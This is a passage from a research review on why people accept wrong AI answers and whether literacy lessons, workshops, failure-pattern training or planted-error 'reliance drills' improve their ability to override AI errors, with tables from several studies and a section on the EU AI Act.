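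### How much is belief and how much is effort?

People's confidence in the AI's wrong answers is strong evidence that they accept those answers because they believe them. Someone who accepts an answer only to save effort should still doubt it. But paid participants with the AI in Marcoccia and colleagues' Study 2 rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average. If they meant that they had a 74% chance of being right, they expected to gain nearly 5 cents from each answer, so answering instead of saying "I don't know" was reasonable given what they mistakenly believed. Avoiding effort may still have contributed, because people who don't check an answer never find the evidence that would lower their confidence.

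The best evidence that people accept wrong answers through lack of effort is the effect of paying them. In Marcoccia and colleagues' Study 3, access to the AI lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points among unpaid people and by 11 among paid people. In Study 4, the loss was 20 points without payment and 13 with it. Stakes of 10 cents removed about a third of the loss in both experiments. In Study 2, they removed only about a tenth, and that reduction could be due to chance.

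The remaining two-thirds of the loss isn't necessarily due to belief, since larger payments might have reduced it further. Marcoccia and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether people trust the AI, find it easier to commit once an answer is available, or are swayed by the answer's fluency.

The link between trust and over-reliance fits both explanations. A person who trusts an AI more is more likely to think a particular answer is right, and also has less reason to spend effort checking it. The benefit of combining payment with feedback also fits both. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to randomly vary both how accurate people believe an AI to be and how hard its answers are to check, while keeping the answers the same. If people accept wrong answers mainly because they skip checks, a high opinion of the AI should increase acceptance of wrong answers much more when checking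 takes some work than when mistakes are obvious at a glance.

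## Do general lessons about AI's limits improve overriding?

A general lesson in AI literacy explains how AI works, warns that it makes mistakes and advises people on using it carefully. This could lead people to check more answers, or teach them signs of a wrong one, such as a step that contradicts the question. It could also just lower their opinion of AI, making them reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

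An experiment can tell these effects apart only if some participants don't get the lesson and everyone sees both right and wrong advice. Researchers can then test whether the lesson improved discrimination, the gap between how often people override wrong advice and how often they override right advice. Few studies do all of this, and one that does had only 36 participants.

### Texts, warnings and disclaimers

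In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly gave Estonian pupils in their last year of school one of two texts about ChatGPT. The shorter text only introduced the chatbot and its strengths. The longer one also explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next piece of a text, described its limits with screenshots of real mistakes, and gave tips on using it. Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text and 0.9 minutes on the shorter one.

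The pupils then did eight maths puzzles. For each one, they saw ChatGPT's solution and decided whether to use it. If they rejected it, they chose from four other answers. The researchers had picked four puzzles that ChatGPT solved and four that it got wrong in ways a careful reader could catch. For example, one puzzle gave four people's ages as 3, 8, 12 and 14, but ChatGPT's working gave one person's age as 6.

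| | Had the lesson (19 pupils) | No lesson (17 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected wrong answers | 51.3% | 44.1% |
| Rejected right answers | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Discrimination | 14.5 points | 25.0 points |

Pupils who had the lesson rejected slightly more of the wrong answers and many more of the right ones. They were therefore worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (a d-prime of about 0.4, compared with 0.7 for the other pupils). If these rates were accurate, the lesson would improve decisions about which answers to accept only when ChatGPT was right less than about 29% of the time.

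The rates are very uncertain, though, because the sample was tiny. Chance could easily have produced the difference in discrimination. Only the rise in rejected right answers was statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages, runs from about 2 to 33 percentage points. The interval for accepted wrong answers runs from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13. Puppart and Aru suggest that any effect on over-reliance is unlikely to be large, but their results are also consistent with the lesson nearly halving it. If other pupils vary as much as these did, an experiment would need roughly 200 in each group to reliably detect a 10-point change in discrimination.

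Puppart and Aru also excluded five pupils who had spent less than 30 seconds on the longer text. This removed the least careful readers from only one group, so the groups were no longer strictly comparable. If the exclusions made any difference, they probably made the lesson look more effective.

The lesson may have told pupils something they already knew. Those who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not clearly so about its limits. They also spent no longer deciding whether to use its solutions (1.56 minutes per puzzle, compared with 1.64), so there is no sign that they checked more. Pupils who took longer over wrong answers rejected more of them, but the same was true of right answers.

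The lesson may have put pupils off ChatGPT in general. Puppart and Aru doubt this because it should also have made pupils accept fewer wrong answers, but pupils did accept fewer, by 7 points. With so few pupils, the results are consistent with the lesson making them more likely to reject right and wrong answers by the same amount.

Pupils who rejected a wrong answer also usually didn't find the right one. Across both groups, pupils rejected wrong answers 69 times and then picked the correct answer 22 times (32%). Guessing among the four options would have given 25%. These pupils needed to be better at solving the puzzles as well as at spotting mistakes.

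Other short texts seem to have worked better. According to Puppart and Aru, Morrill and Noetel (2023) found that a five-minute text on AI literacy reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. If so, people rejected more wrong answers and kept more right ones, so they got better at telling the two apart. But Puppart and Aru describe both changes as concerning incorrect recommendations, which can't be true of under-reliance, and the title of Morrill and Noetel's paper mentions only over-reliance. This is encouraging but weak evidence that a short text can improve overriding.

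A warning may be more useful if it specifies when an AI is likely to fail. In *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), Chiang and Yin studied what happens when a machine-learning model is given data unlike its training data. For example, a system trained to value city flats might have to value a farmhouse. Puppart and Aru report that a short text warning people that AI performs worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced over-reliance.

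People can act on such a warning only if they recognise that a case is unfamiliar. If they become more cautious about farmhouses but still trust the system with flats, they get better at telling good valuations from bad ones. If they become more cautious about every valuation, they also reject more good ones. Over-reliance falls in both cases, so a fall doesn't show which of these happened.

A disclaimer, such as a reminder to verify what the AI says, is usually even shorter. Bo, Wan and Anderson tested such reminders in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). Puppart and Aru cite it as evidence that disclaimers reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. Bo and colleagues, however, concluded that the interventions they tested reduced over-reliance but generally did not make people's reliance more appropriate.

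That is to be expected, because a reminder that accompanies right and wrong answers alike gives no clue about which to doubt. It can help people tell them apart only by getting them to check. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues showed that people often don't check when it takes a lot of effort for little reward.

### Practising instead of reading

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a lesson with much more practice, a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt (the instructions a user types into a chatbot) would get a good answer. They tried it, judged the answer, and revised the prompt or asked another question if necessary.

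Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended the workshop and 40 who had not each worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Every problem came with a suggested prompt. Three prompts contained the details the chatbot needed, while the other three left out important information and so tended to get poor answers. The researchers didn't tell the pupils this. Pupils could use the suggested prompt or write their own, judge the chatbot's answer, ask follow-up questions and then write a final answer in their own words.

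| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used a good prompt as given | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Used a weak prompt as given | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a weak prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Pupils who had attended the workshop were about twice as likely to ask a follow-up question after using a weak prompt. Clerc and colleagues analysed follow-up questions only after weak prompts, so this result alone doesn't show whether pupils had learned to recognise poor answers or to question everything. But questioning a good answer does less harm than rejecting it, because the pupil loses only a little time and still has the answer.

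The best evidence that the workshop helped pupils tell good answers from bad ones comes from their judgements of whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Among pupils who had not attended, the odds of judging an answer correct were about twice as high after a good prompt as after a weak one. Among those who had, the odds were about five times as high, if the statistical model uses the pupils who had not attended as its baseline. Workshop pupils' opinion of an answer therefore depended more on whether it was likely to be good.

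This result covers only answers to prompts that pupils used as given. Pupils from the workshop had already replaced nearly half of the weak prompts, so the two groups judged somewhat different sets of answers. The workshop pupils also seemed better at telling good prompts from weak ones (d-prime of 0.53 versus 0.28), but that difference could be due to chance.

Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop helped pupils act on the problems they noticed more than it helped them notice problems. Among pupils who attended the workshop, those who were better at telling the prompts apart got higher final scores, but the other pupils showed no reliable link between the two. This fits the idea that people often have doubts but don't act on them. The evidence is weak, though, because the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

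The workshop may also have made pupils better at replacing what they rejected. Pupils who had not attended scored about 4 points lower (out of 20) when they replaced a good prompt than when they used it, while pupils who had attended scored about 2 points higher. An unnecessary override does less damage if the person can produce something just as good.

The school timetable, rather than random assignment, determined which classes attended, and some classes may already have been better at science, which the study did not measure beforehand. The analysis also ignored the effects of sharing teachers and classmates, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Pupils who have just had a lesson on questioning chatbots may also question them partly because they think the researchers want them to.

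In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of practice with 274 American adults. About half spent roughly 15 minutes playing LLMimic, a game in which they acted as a large language model in training. They predicted the next word in a text, imitated sample answers and picked which of two acceptable answers would earn the higher reward. The others watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI.

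Participants then talked to a chatbot that either asked them to donate to the charity Save the Children, asked for money without naming a cause, or recommended "featured" hotels. No real money changed hands. The odds that the chatbot persuaded a participant were 42% lower after the game than after the video. When the chatbot asked for money without naming a cause, it persuaded 32% of people who had watched the video. If the reduction was the same in that situation, the game would have lowered this to about 22%. The effect is uncertain, because the data fit anything from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds.

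The chatbot persuaded fewer people in all three situations, including when it asked for a charitable donation. Declining to give to Save the Children doesn't mean that someone has caught an AI error. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may make people more resistant to AI persuasion in general, whether the request is manipulative or legitimate.

They also found some signs that people were more discerning. Among those the chatbot persuaded, people who had played the game pledged more to the charity ($72 on average, compared with $63) and less to the chatbot that gave no cause ($43, compared with $61). But the game changed how many people the chatbot persuaded, so the groups being compared may contain different kinds of people. The experiment had no right and wrong answers, so it could not measure whether people overrode wrong outputs more often than right ones.

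It is unclear why the game worked. It raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but those ratings did not predict whom the chatbot persuaded. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts after the game and the video, so lower trust doesn't explain the result either. The game also included examples of manipulation and showed how language models use emotional appeals. People may have become better at recognising sales tactics without understanding much more about AI.

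### Training for professionals

Professionals can still be misled by wrong AI advice even after long training. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

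Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. Doctors could ignore the recommendations and use conventional sources instead.

Experts scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The second group's advice contained errors in only half of the cases. If those errors didn't lower scores on the other cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they occurred.

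The doctors still caught or avoided many of the errors. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group given error-free advice and 76.1% in the group whose advice included errors. If the whole difference came from the cases with errors, doctors were still right in about 62% of those cases.

The trial shows that trained doctors are still vulnerable, but not whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it. Doctors without the training might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30.

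None of the doctors worked without AI either, so the errors may not have caused the whole 14-point difference by misleading doctors. Doctors with error-free advice got useful help on all six cases, while the others got it on only three. Some of the difference may therefore come from the help the second group missed, rather than from correct diagnoses they abandoned because of the errors.

Training in how to use AI could even worsen over-reliance. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, studied management consultants. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks that it does badly, which may look equally difficult. One task beyond the frontier was to write a memo recommending what a company should do, using interview comments and financial data. Some consultants worked alone, some used GPT, and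 some used GPT after an overview of prompting.

According to MIT Sloan, consultants who used GPT without the overview scored 13 percentage points below those who worked alone, and those who used it with the overview scored 24 points below. Dell'Acqua explained that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends".

The overview may have made consultants more confident in GPT's answers, or helped them get answers that were more convincing but still wrong. Either could explain the additional 11-point loss. But the overview taught consultants how to get more out of AI, so the result is weak evidence about lessons on AI's limits. The result also doesn't show whether the overview affected how well consultants could tell GPT's right answers from its wrong ones, because GPT was likely to mislead people on this task. The same willingness to follow GPT would have helped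 on a task it did well.

### Why the results differ

The five studies with the most detailed results differ in almost every respect:

| Study | Lesson | Group without the lesson? | Right and wrong advice? | Did discrimination rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | 3 minutes of extra reading | Yes | Yes | No sign of it |
| Clerc and colleagues | 2-hour workshop | Yes, but not random | Yes, good and poor answers | Probably, for judgements of answers |
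| Fan and colleagues | 15-minute game | Yes | No | Not measured |
| Qazi and colleagues | 20-hour course | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Prompting overview | Yes | No, mostly wrong | Not measured |

The workshop and the game, which both involved practice, changed behaviour in the intended direction. But some texts and warnings also reduced over-reliance, so people may not need practice. Practice does seem to be a good way to teach people about AI. In an experiment with 605 people, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) found interactive simulations effective for teaching ideas such as bias in language models. But they measured what people learned about AI, and people may learn a lot about bias without getting any better at catching a wrong answer.

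The length of the training doesn't explain the results any better. The longest course had no untrained comparison group, and a 15-minute game changed behaviour while three minutes of reading had no clear benefit. The workshop was longer and more practical than Puppart and Aru's text, so comparing the two can't separate the effects of time and practice.

The choice of measure probably matters more. Most of the favourable results concern people resisting AI, by accepting fewer wrong answers or turning down a chatbot's request. A lesson that only made people suspicious would do well on such measures. Puppart and Aru detected their text's possible harm only because they also counted the right answers that pupils rejected. If they had shown pupils only wrong answers, the text would have looked harmless and perhaps slightly helpful.

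Self-ratings can be misleading too. Puppart and Aru's pupils felt better informed after the lesson but made no better decisions. In the French study, pupils' ratings of their own familiarity with AI and trust in it barely correlated with their final scores (0.01). A school that judges a course by asking pupils how much they learned could easily keep an ineffective course.

The tasks also differed in how hard mistakes were to find. To catch ChatGPT's errors in the maths puzzles, pupils had to follow a long piece of reasoning and often solve the puzzle themselves. The pupils in the workshop had practised a simpler check, comparing the prompt with the task to see whether anything was missing. A general lesson may help most when it teaches a quick check that people can use in many situations.

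It is also unclear how long any benefit lasts. Clerc and colleagues tested pupils after two days, and the other experiments with pupils and the game tested people in the same session as the lesson.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires companies that develop AI systems, and organisations that use them, to support AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) relaxed this duty in July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the amended duty "mandatory but measured". Organisations must now take steps to help their employees, and anyone else who operates AI for them, learn enough about it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

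Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amended article doesn't require any individual to reach a specific level of AI literacy. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. The Commission had proposed dropping the direct duty on organisations and leaving it to governments and itself to encourage AI literacy, but the European Parliament rejected this.

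Article 14 deals with overriding more directly. It requires developers to supply "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, in a way that lets people oversee them. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. These duties don't apply yet, because the amendment postponed the deadlines for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports.

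Neither article requires an organisation to show that its staff override AI more accurately after training. An employer might try to meet the literacy duty with a short text like the one Puppart and Aru tested, even though that text may have led pupils to reject more correct answers. Knowing about automation bias also doesn't guarantee that people will avoid it. The doctors in Pakistan had studied how to evaluate AI output critically, but wrong advice still lowered their scores.

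## Does it help to teach where a particular system fails?

People could be taught which of an AI system's answers to doubt, not just that AI makes mistakes. They would learn the system's failure patterns, which are describable types of cases that it often gets wrong. For example, someone who sorts bird photographs with an AI might learn that it often confuses two kinds of woodpecker. People who know a system's failure patterns should be able to override more of its wrong answers while still accepting most of its right ones.

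### Letting trainees see the aid fail

Psychologists studied this kind of training long before chatbots, because pilots and operators of automated plants can rely on automation so much that they neglect to monitor it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found in 2008 that trainees who had experienced an automated aid's failures checked its output more carefully afterwards, as Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey note in *Misuse of automation* (2010). More checking doesn't guarantee that people will reject wrong advice, and Reichenbach and colleagues measured both.

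Researchers trained 88 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When a fault such as a blocked valve occurred, an automated aid gave a diagnosis, which the students could check against the system's readings before accepting it. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could be wrong, and half of them also received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave every student 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

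Of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail, 9 (20%) accepted that last diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 (5%) who had seen an early failure.

The early failure affected how thoroughly students checked readings for longer than it affected their trust. Trust fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but these students went on checking 97% of the relevant readings, compared with 92% among students who had seen no early failure.

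Checking didn't always help. Of the 11 students who accepted the last diagnosis, five had looked at every reading they needed. Four of those five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen, so they had apparently opened the readings without taking them in.

Reichenbach and colleagues don't report how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so we can't tell from the experiment whether students got better at telling correct diagnoses from incorrect ones. But a student who checks more after a failure can still accept a diagnosis that turns out to be right.

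Trainees seem to learn to catch only the kind of failure they have experienced. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used a similar simulation and analysed the results of 23 students. They warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only about half experienced failures in training, when the aid raised no alarm for two faults. When the aid later missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only been warned overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms. But when the aid raised an alarm and gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of students overall followed the diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups.

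An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper found the reverse, according to Bahner and colleagues. Trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't look for faults any more often while the alarm was silent. Each group in the 2008 study had only about a dozen students, so the study could have missed a small spillover. Still, both results suggest that people learn to distrust the function they have seen fail.

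*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of such research, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. This is right if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two students still followed a wrong diagnosis after seeing an earlier wrong one. But reducing the bias from 20% to 5% would be valuable in most workplaces.

### Turning a system's errors into rules

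The researchers in these experiments knew how the aid would fail because they had planned its failures. With a real AI system, someone has to discover the patterns first. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a method that does most of this automatically. One of their tests used an AI that looks for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars. The method has six steps:

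1. Collect examples. For each photograph, the researchers need the correct answer, the AI's answer, a person's answer without the AI, and whether people relied on the AI when they had it.
2. Group them. Software places similar photographs close together in an abstract space, then searches for regions where people would do better by relying on the AI more or less than they do.
3. Describe each group. A language model sees examples from inside and outside a region and writes a description of what sets the region apart. The software looks for photographs that don't fit the description, and the language model revises it.
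4. Turn each description into a rule, either to use the AI's answer or to ignore it.
5. Practise. The user judges a photograph from the region, learns whether they and the AI were right, and then sees the rule with more examples. At the end, they repeat the ones they got wrong.
6. Test the user on new photographs without feedback.

In one case, the first description was of highways at night in various kinds of weather. The software found a similar photograph outside the region, which showed a city street full of cars, and the final description specified an uncongested highway.

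The search in the second step values a region by how much its rule would improve people's decisions:

gain = right decisions if people follow the rule − right decisions if they keep to their habits

Suppose a region contains 50 photographs and people usually get 35 right with the AI's help. If they would get 42 right by ignoring the AI, the rule "ignore the AI" adds 7 correct answers. The gain depends on how good people are as well as on how often the AI errs. If an AI is wrong about half of the photographs of foggy junctions but people are wrong about 60% of them, teaching people to ignore the AI on those photographs won't help.

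### Do people make better decisions with the rules?

An earlier version of the training left people to work out the rules for themselves. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) tested it on crowd workers who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The researchers simulated the AI because the errors of a real model they had examined formed only a few small groups. The simulated AI was always right on some topics, such as music or films, and always wrong on others. After nine practice questions, people got 15 new ones and could either answer each one themselves or let the AI answer it, without seeing its answer first.

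The 50 people who had the training averaged 58.2 on a 100-point measure of how closely their answers matched the correct ones, and the 50 who didn't averaged 57.6. The untrained group had an advantage, because they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

Half of the people who had the training worked out the right rules. They averaged 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other half, though they may simply have been more able or more attentive. Even those who worked out the rules often failed to apply them. They averaged only 53 on the questions they left to the AI, but would have averaged close to 100 if they had left it only the topics it was good at.

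The 2023 training gave people the rules in writing. In the traffic-light experiment, about 50 people in each group judged 20 photographs:

| | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with the AI, no training | 77.2% |
| People with the AI, practice and feedback but no written rules | 80.4% |
| People with the AI, full training | 82.6% |

The full training raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points compared with no training. People also used the AI's answer more often after the training, but that alone can't explain the gain, because the people and the AI were about equally accurate. Using the AI's answer more often at random would have left accuracy near 79%. People must have got better at choosing between the AI's answer and their own, or at spotting traffic lights.

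The written rules may not account for the whole improvement. Practice and feedback without them came with a gain of 3.2 points, and the remaining difference of 2.2 points could easily be due to chance. The untrained group also knew something about the AI's weaknesses, because everyone saw a summary of its performance that included its accuracy on photographs with one to four traffic lights (62%) and with more than five (90%). The experiment therefore tested what the training added to that summary.

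In a second experiment, people answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. The training made no detectable difference. People answered 74.4% of the questions correctly after the training and 75.0% without it, and the data are consistent with any effect from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 4.

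Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. People scored only 52.8% alone while GPT-3.5 scored 72.9%, so they could correct few of its mistakes. GPT-3.5's explanations also often expressed uncertainty, for instance by stating that a question lacked information, so people may have had a good idea which answers to doubt without training.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested showing people a warning when they reached a case the AI was likely to get wrong. They recruited 225 people to detect fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. The AI's answers were simulated and were right on 95% of ordinary cases, but on only 40% of cases in one problem group and 20% in another. Some participants saw a note on each case in those groups, for example that the AI was only 20% accurate on that type.

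People who had the AI and the warnings were more accurate than people who worked alone, by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds. They did no better on satellite images, which people already classified correctly about 90% of the time. But people with the warnings were not clearly more accurate overall than people who had the AI without them in any of the tasks, so much of the benefit may have come from the AI itself.

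The warnings helped people most when they were identifying woodpeckers. The AI often confused two species, and people who saw its answers without a warning did worse than people with no AI, but the warning eliminated this gap. Cabrera and colleagues also think that warnings on some cases made people more willing to accept the AI's answers on the others, which would mean fewer detrimental overrides.

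With hotel reviews, the warnings made no clear difference in the cases they covered. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. They could have done better by overriding it, because a review is either genuine or fake. If an AI is right only 20% of the time, someone who always gives the opposite answer will be right 80% of the time. This doesn't work with ten species of bird, where ruling out one answer leaves nine.

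### How many errors does a pattern cover?

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the training had failed on exam questions. One possibility was that GPT-3.5's errors were too scattered to form patterns worth teaching. They measured patterns with two numbers:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern / all errors

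error ratio = wrong answers within the pattern / right answers within the pattern

Suppose an AI gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong. A pattern fits 100 of the cases, and the AI gets 60 of those wrong and 40 right. The pattern's coverage is the share of all errors it fits, 60/200 or 0.30. Its error ratio is the number of wrong answers it fits divided by the number of right ones, 60/40 or 1.5. A useful pattern needs both numbers to be fairly high. The pattern "complex problems" might cover most of an AI's errors, but it would also fit many right answers.

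A rule can catch only the errors in the cases it covers. A pupil who followed the rule perfectly would override the AI in all 100 of those cases and accept its answer in the other 900. The pupil would catch 60 errors and miss 140, and would also override 40 of the AI's 800 right answers. That amounts to rejecting 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, a d-prime of about 1.1. The used-car shoppers caught more of the AI's mistakes but also rejected far more of its right answers, so their d-prime was only 0.3.

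Catching an error improves the result only if the pupil then gives a right answer:

| Pupil's own accuracy on the 100 cases | Accuracy over all 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| 20% | 78% |
| 40% | 80% |
| 70% | 83% |
| 100% | 86% |

Always accepting the AI's answer would give 80% accuracy. The AI is right on 40% of the cases in the pattern, so the rule helps only if the pupil is right on more than 40% of them. In general, the pupil's accuracy on those cases has to exceed 1 / (1 + error ratio).

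Stringham and colleagues counted a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5. At that threshold the AI is still right two-thirds of the time, so anyone less accurate than that would do worse by following a rule against using it. To find patterns, they grouped questions by existing labels, using the subject for the exam questions and the 49 curriculum standards for MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school maths problems.

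| Model and questions | Patterns worth teaching | Share of errors covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, school maths | 1 | 11.2% |
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-3.5, health exams | 2 | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5, maths exams | 5 | 100% |

Someone who learned GPT-4o's single pattern perfectly and accepted all its other answers would still miss 88.8% of its errors on the school problems. The 100% for maths exams is less useful than it looks because every maths subject passed the threshold. Anyone who followed the five patterns would reject all of GPT-3.5's answers on these exams, including the right ones.

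The analysis leaves out one curriculum standard with 0% accuracy to avoid skewing the results. But a type of problem that a model always gets wrong would be the best one to teach, so unless the answer key was faulty, the figures for school maths may be too low.

So teachable patterns existed, but software was not very good at finding them. Stringham and colleagues tested whether several methods could rediscover patterns the researchers already knew about, and had a language model score each match from 1 to 5. They judged that a description scoring 4 was generally detailed enough to teach, while one scoring 3 often left out something important. The method from the traffic-light experiment averaged between 2.4 and 3.3 on different sets of errors. Giving GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and asking what they had in common worked better on most sets, averaging between 2.9 and 4.5.

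For instance, the traffic-light method described errors in abstract algebra as "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which is too broad to help anyone decide which maths answers to doubt. The scores also reward a method for finding known patterns without penalising it for false ones, so even a high-scoring method might teach people some bad rules.

### Predicting an error without having a better answer

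Stringham and colleagues also question whether accuracy is the right test of the training, since someone may rightly doubt an AI's answer without knowing the correct one. They propose measuring whether people can predict when the AI will fail. They asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 exam questions. The participants then learned the rules from the earlier exam experiment and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 improved, and the average gain was statistically significant.

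This evidence is weaker than it seems. There was no untrained group, so some of the gain may come from seeing the questions twice. The scoring is a bigger problem. Five of the 20 questions fitted none of the rules, and the right response was apparently to recognise this, which nobody could do before learning the rules. Scores on these five questions rose from 0% to 63%.

Those five questions alone would have raised the average score by about 16 percentage points. The total gain was 11 points for people with a graduate background in computer science and 20 points for the others, so most or all of the improvement may have come from questions that didn't test whether people could predict an error. A caption in the paper also describes the correct options as "based on the onboarding", which suggests the test measured how well people had learned the rules more than how well they could predict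 GPT-3.5's actual mistakes.

Participants also applied the rules too broadly. One rule was that GPT-3.5 does well on sociology, and they seem to have applied it to questions about moral dilemmas, which no rule mentioned. Their accuracy on those questions fell from 64% to 12%.

Participants in this study didn't see GPT-3.5's answers or give their own, so it didn't test whether better predictions lead to better decisions. The earlier finding that training didn't raise accuracy came from different people, so the two results are hard to compare. Both could be true, though, because people who score 53% on exam questions by themselves will often replace a wrong answer with another wrong answer, as Xu and colleagues' participants usually did. Outside an experiment, someone who doubts an answer can look it up or ask a colleague, so predicting errors may be more useful at work than in a test.

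### When the system changes

A rule about where a system fails can become harmful when the developer updates the system. In the earlier pattern of 100 cases, suppose an update raises the number the AI gets right from 40 to 90. Before the update, a user who gets 70 right gained 30 correct answers by overriding the AI every time. If they keep following the rule, they now get 20 fewer right than the AI would.

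An update can also introduce errors where users have learned to expect none. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who learns over a year that an AI's advice on elderly patients is reliable. The developer then releases a version that is more accurate overall, at 98%, but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor has good reason to accept its advice, and so will be wrong more often with those patients.

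Developers can try to avoid such surprises. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) uses a "compatibility score", which approaches 1 as an update makes fewer new mistakes. Suppose the old version was right on 800 of 1,000 cases and the new one is right on 900, including 760 of the original 800. The new version keeps 95% of the old right answers, so it scores 0.95, but it makes 40 mistakes that users have no reason to expect. Training a model to score higher will probably make it less accurate, because it has to imitate the old version. Cabrera and colleagues suggest releasing new descriptions of the AI's behaviour with each update instead, though users would then have to unlearn the old ones.

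GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which were used in these studies, are far behind the models of late 2026, so a list of the school maths problems they get wrong is of little use now. The method may still work on newer systems, but these experiments can't show that.

Errors are also harder to teach when a system is better, because it makes fewer of them. Suppose an AI gets only 10 of 1,000 cases wrong, and 6 of those errors fit a pattern of 30 cases. The pattern's coverage is high, at 0.6, but its error ratio is only 0.25 (6 errors to 24 correct answers). A person who always overrode the AI in those 30 cases would have to be right more than 80% of the time to do better than it, and would see an error of this kind only about once in 170 cases overall. Stringham and colleagues argue that even a low error ratio may justify a warning in medicine, where mistakes have serious consequences. Because the AI is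 usually right even in these cases, the warning should probably tell people to check its answer rather than reject it.

### Planting errors to test people

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing whether people would notice such errors through reliance drills, in which an organisation secretly puts mistakes into an AI's output and checks whether its staff reject them. Many companies already run similar tests by sending employees fake scam emails.

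Hunter and colleagues' main example is a clinic where doctors use AI to draft emails to patients. In a drill, the organisers would plant a mistake that could affect a patient's health and that a doctor working alone would be unlikely to make. They would need to be able to stop the drill before it did any harm, and afterwards make sure that no patient had acted on the wrong advice. A doctor who missed the mistake would get a warning at first, and perhaps a course if it happened again. Hunter and colleagues accept that some settings, such as the control of nuclear weapons, are too dangerous for drills on live systems.

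Someone who rejected everything the AI produced would pass every drill. Hunter and colleagues recognise that staff may overreact to drills and rely on the AI too little, and they recommend talking to staff afterwards to prevent this. An organisation could also count how often staff reject output that it hasn't altered, which would show whether they can tell correct output from incorrect output.

Trainees in the spacecraft simulation became more careful only about the kind of failure they had experienced, so staff trained on planted mistakes may learn to catch those kinds and still miss others. Trainers can produce mistakes by instructing a language model to mislead the user, but these may not resemble the ones the model makes by accident.

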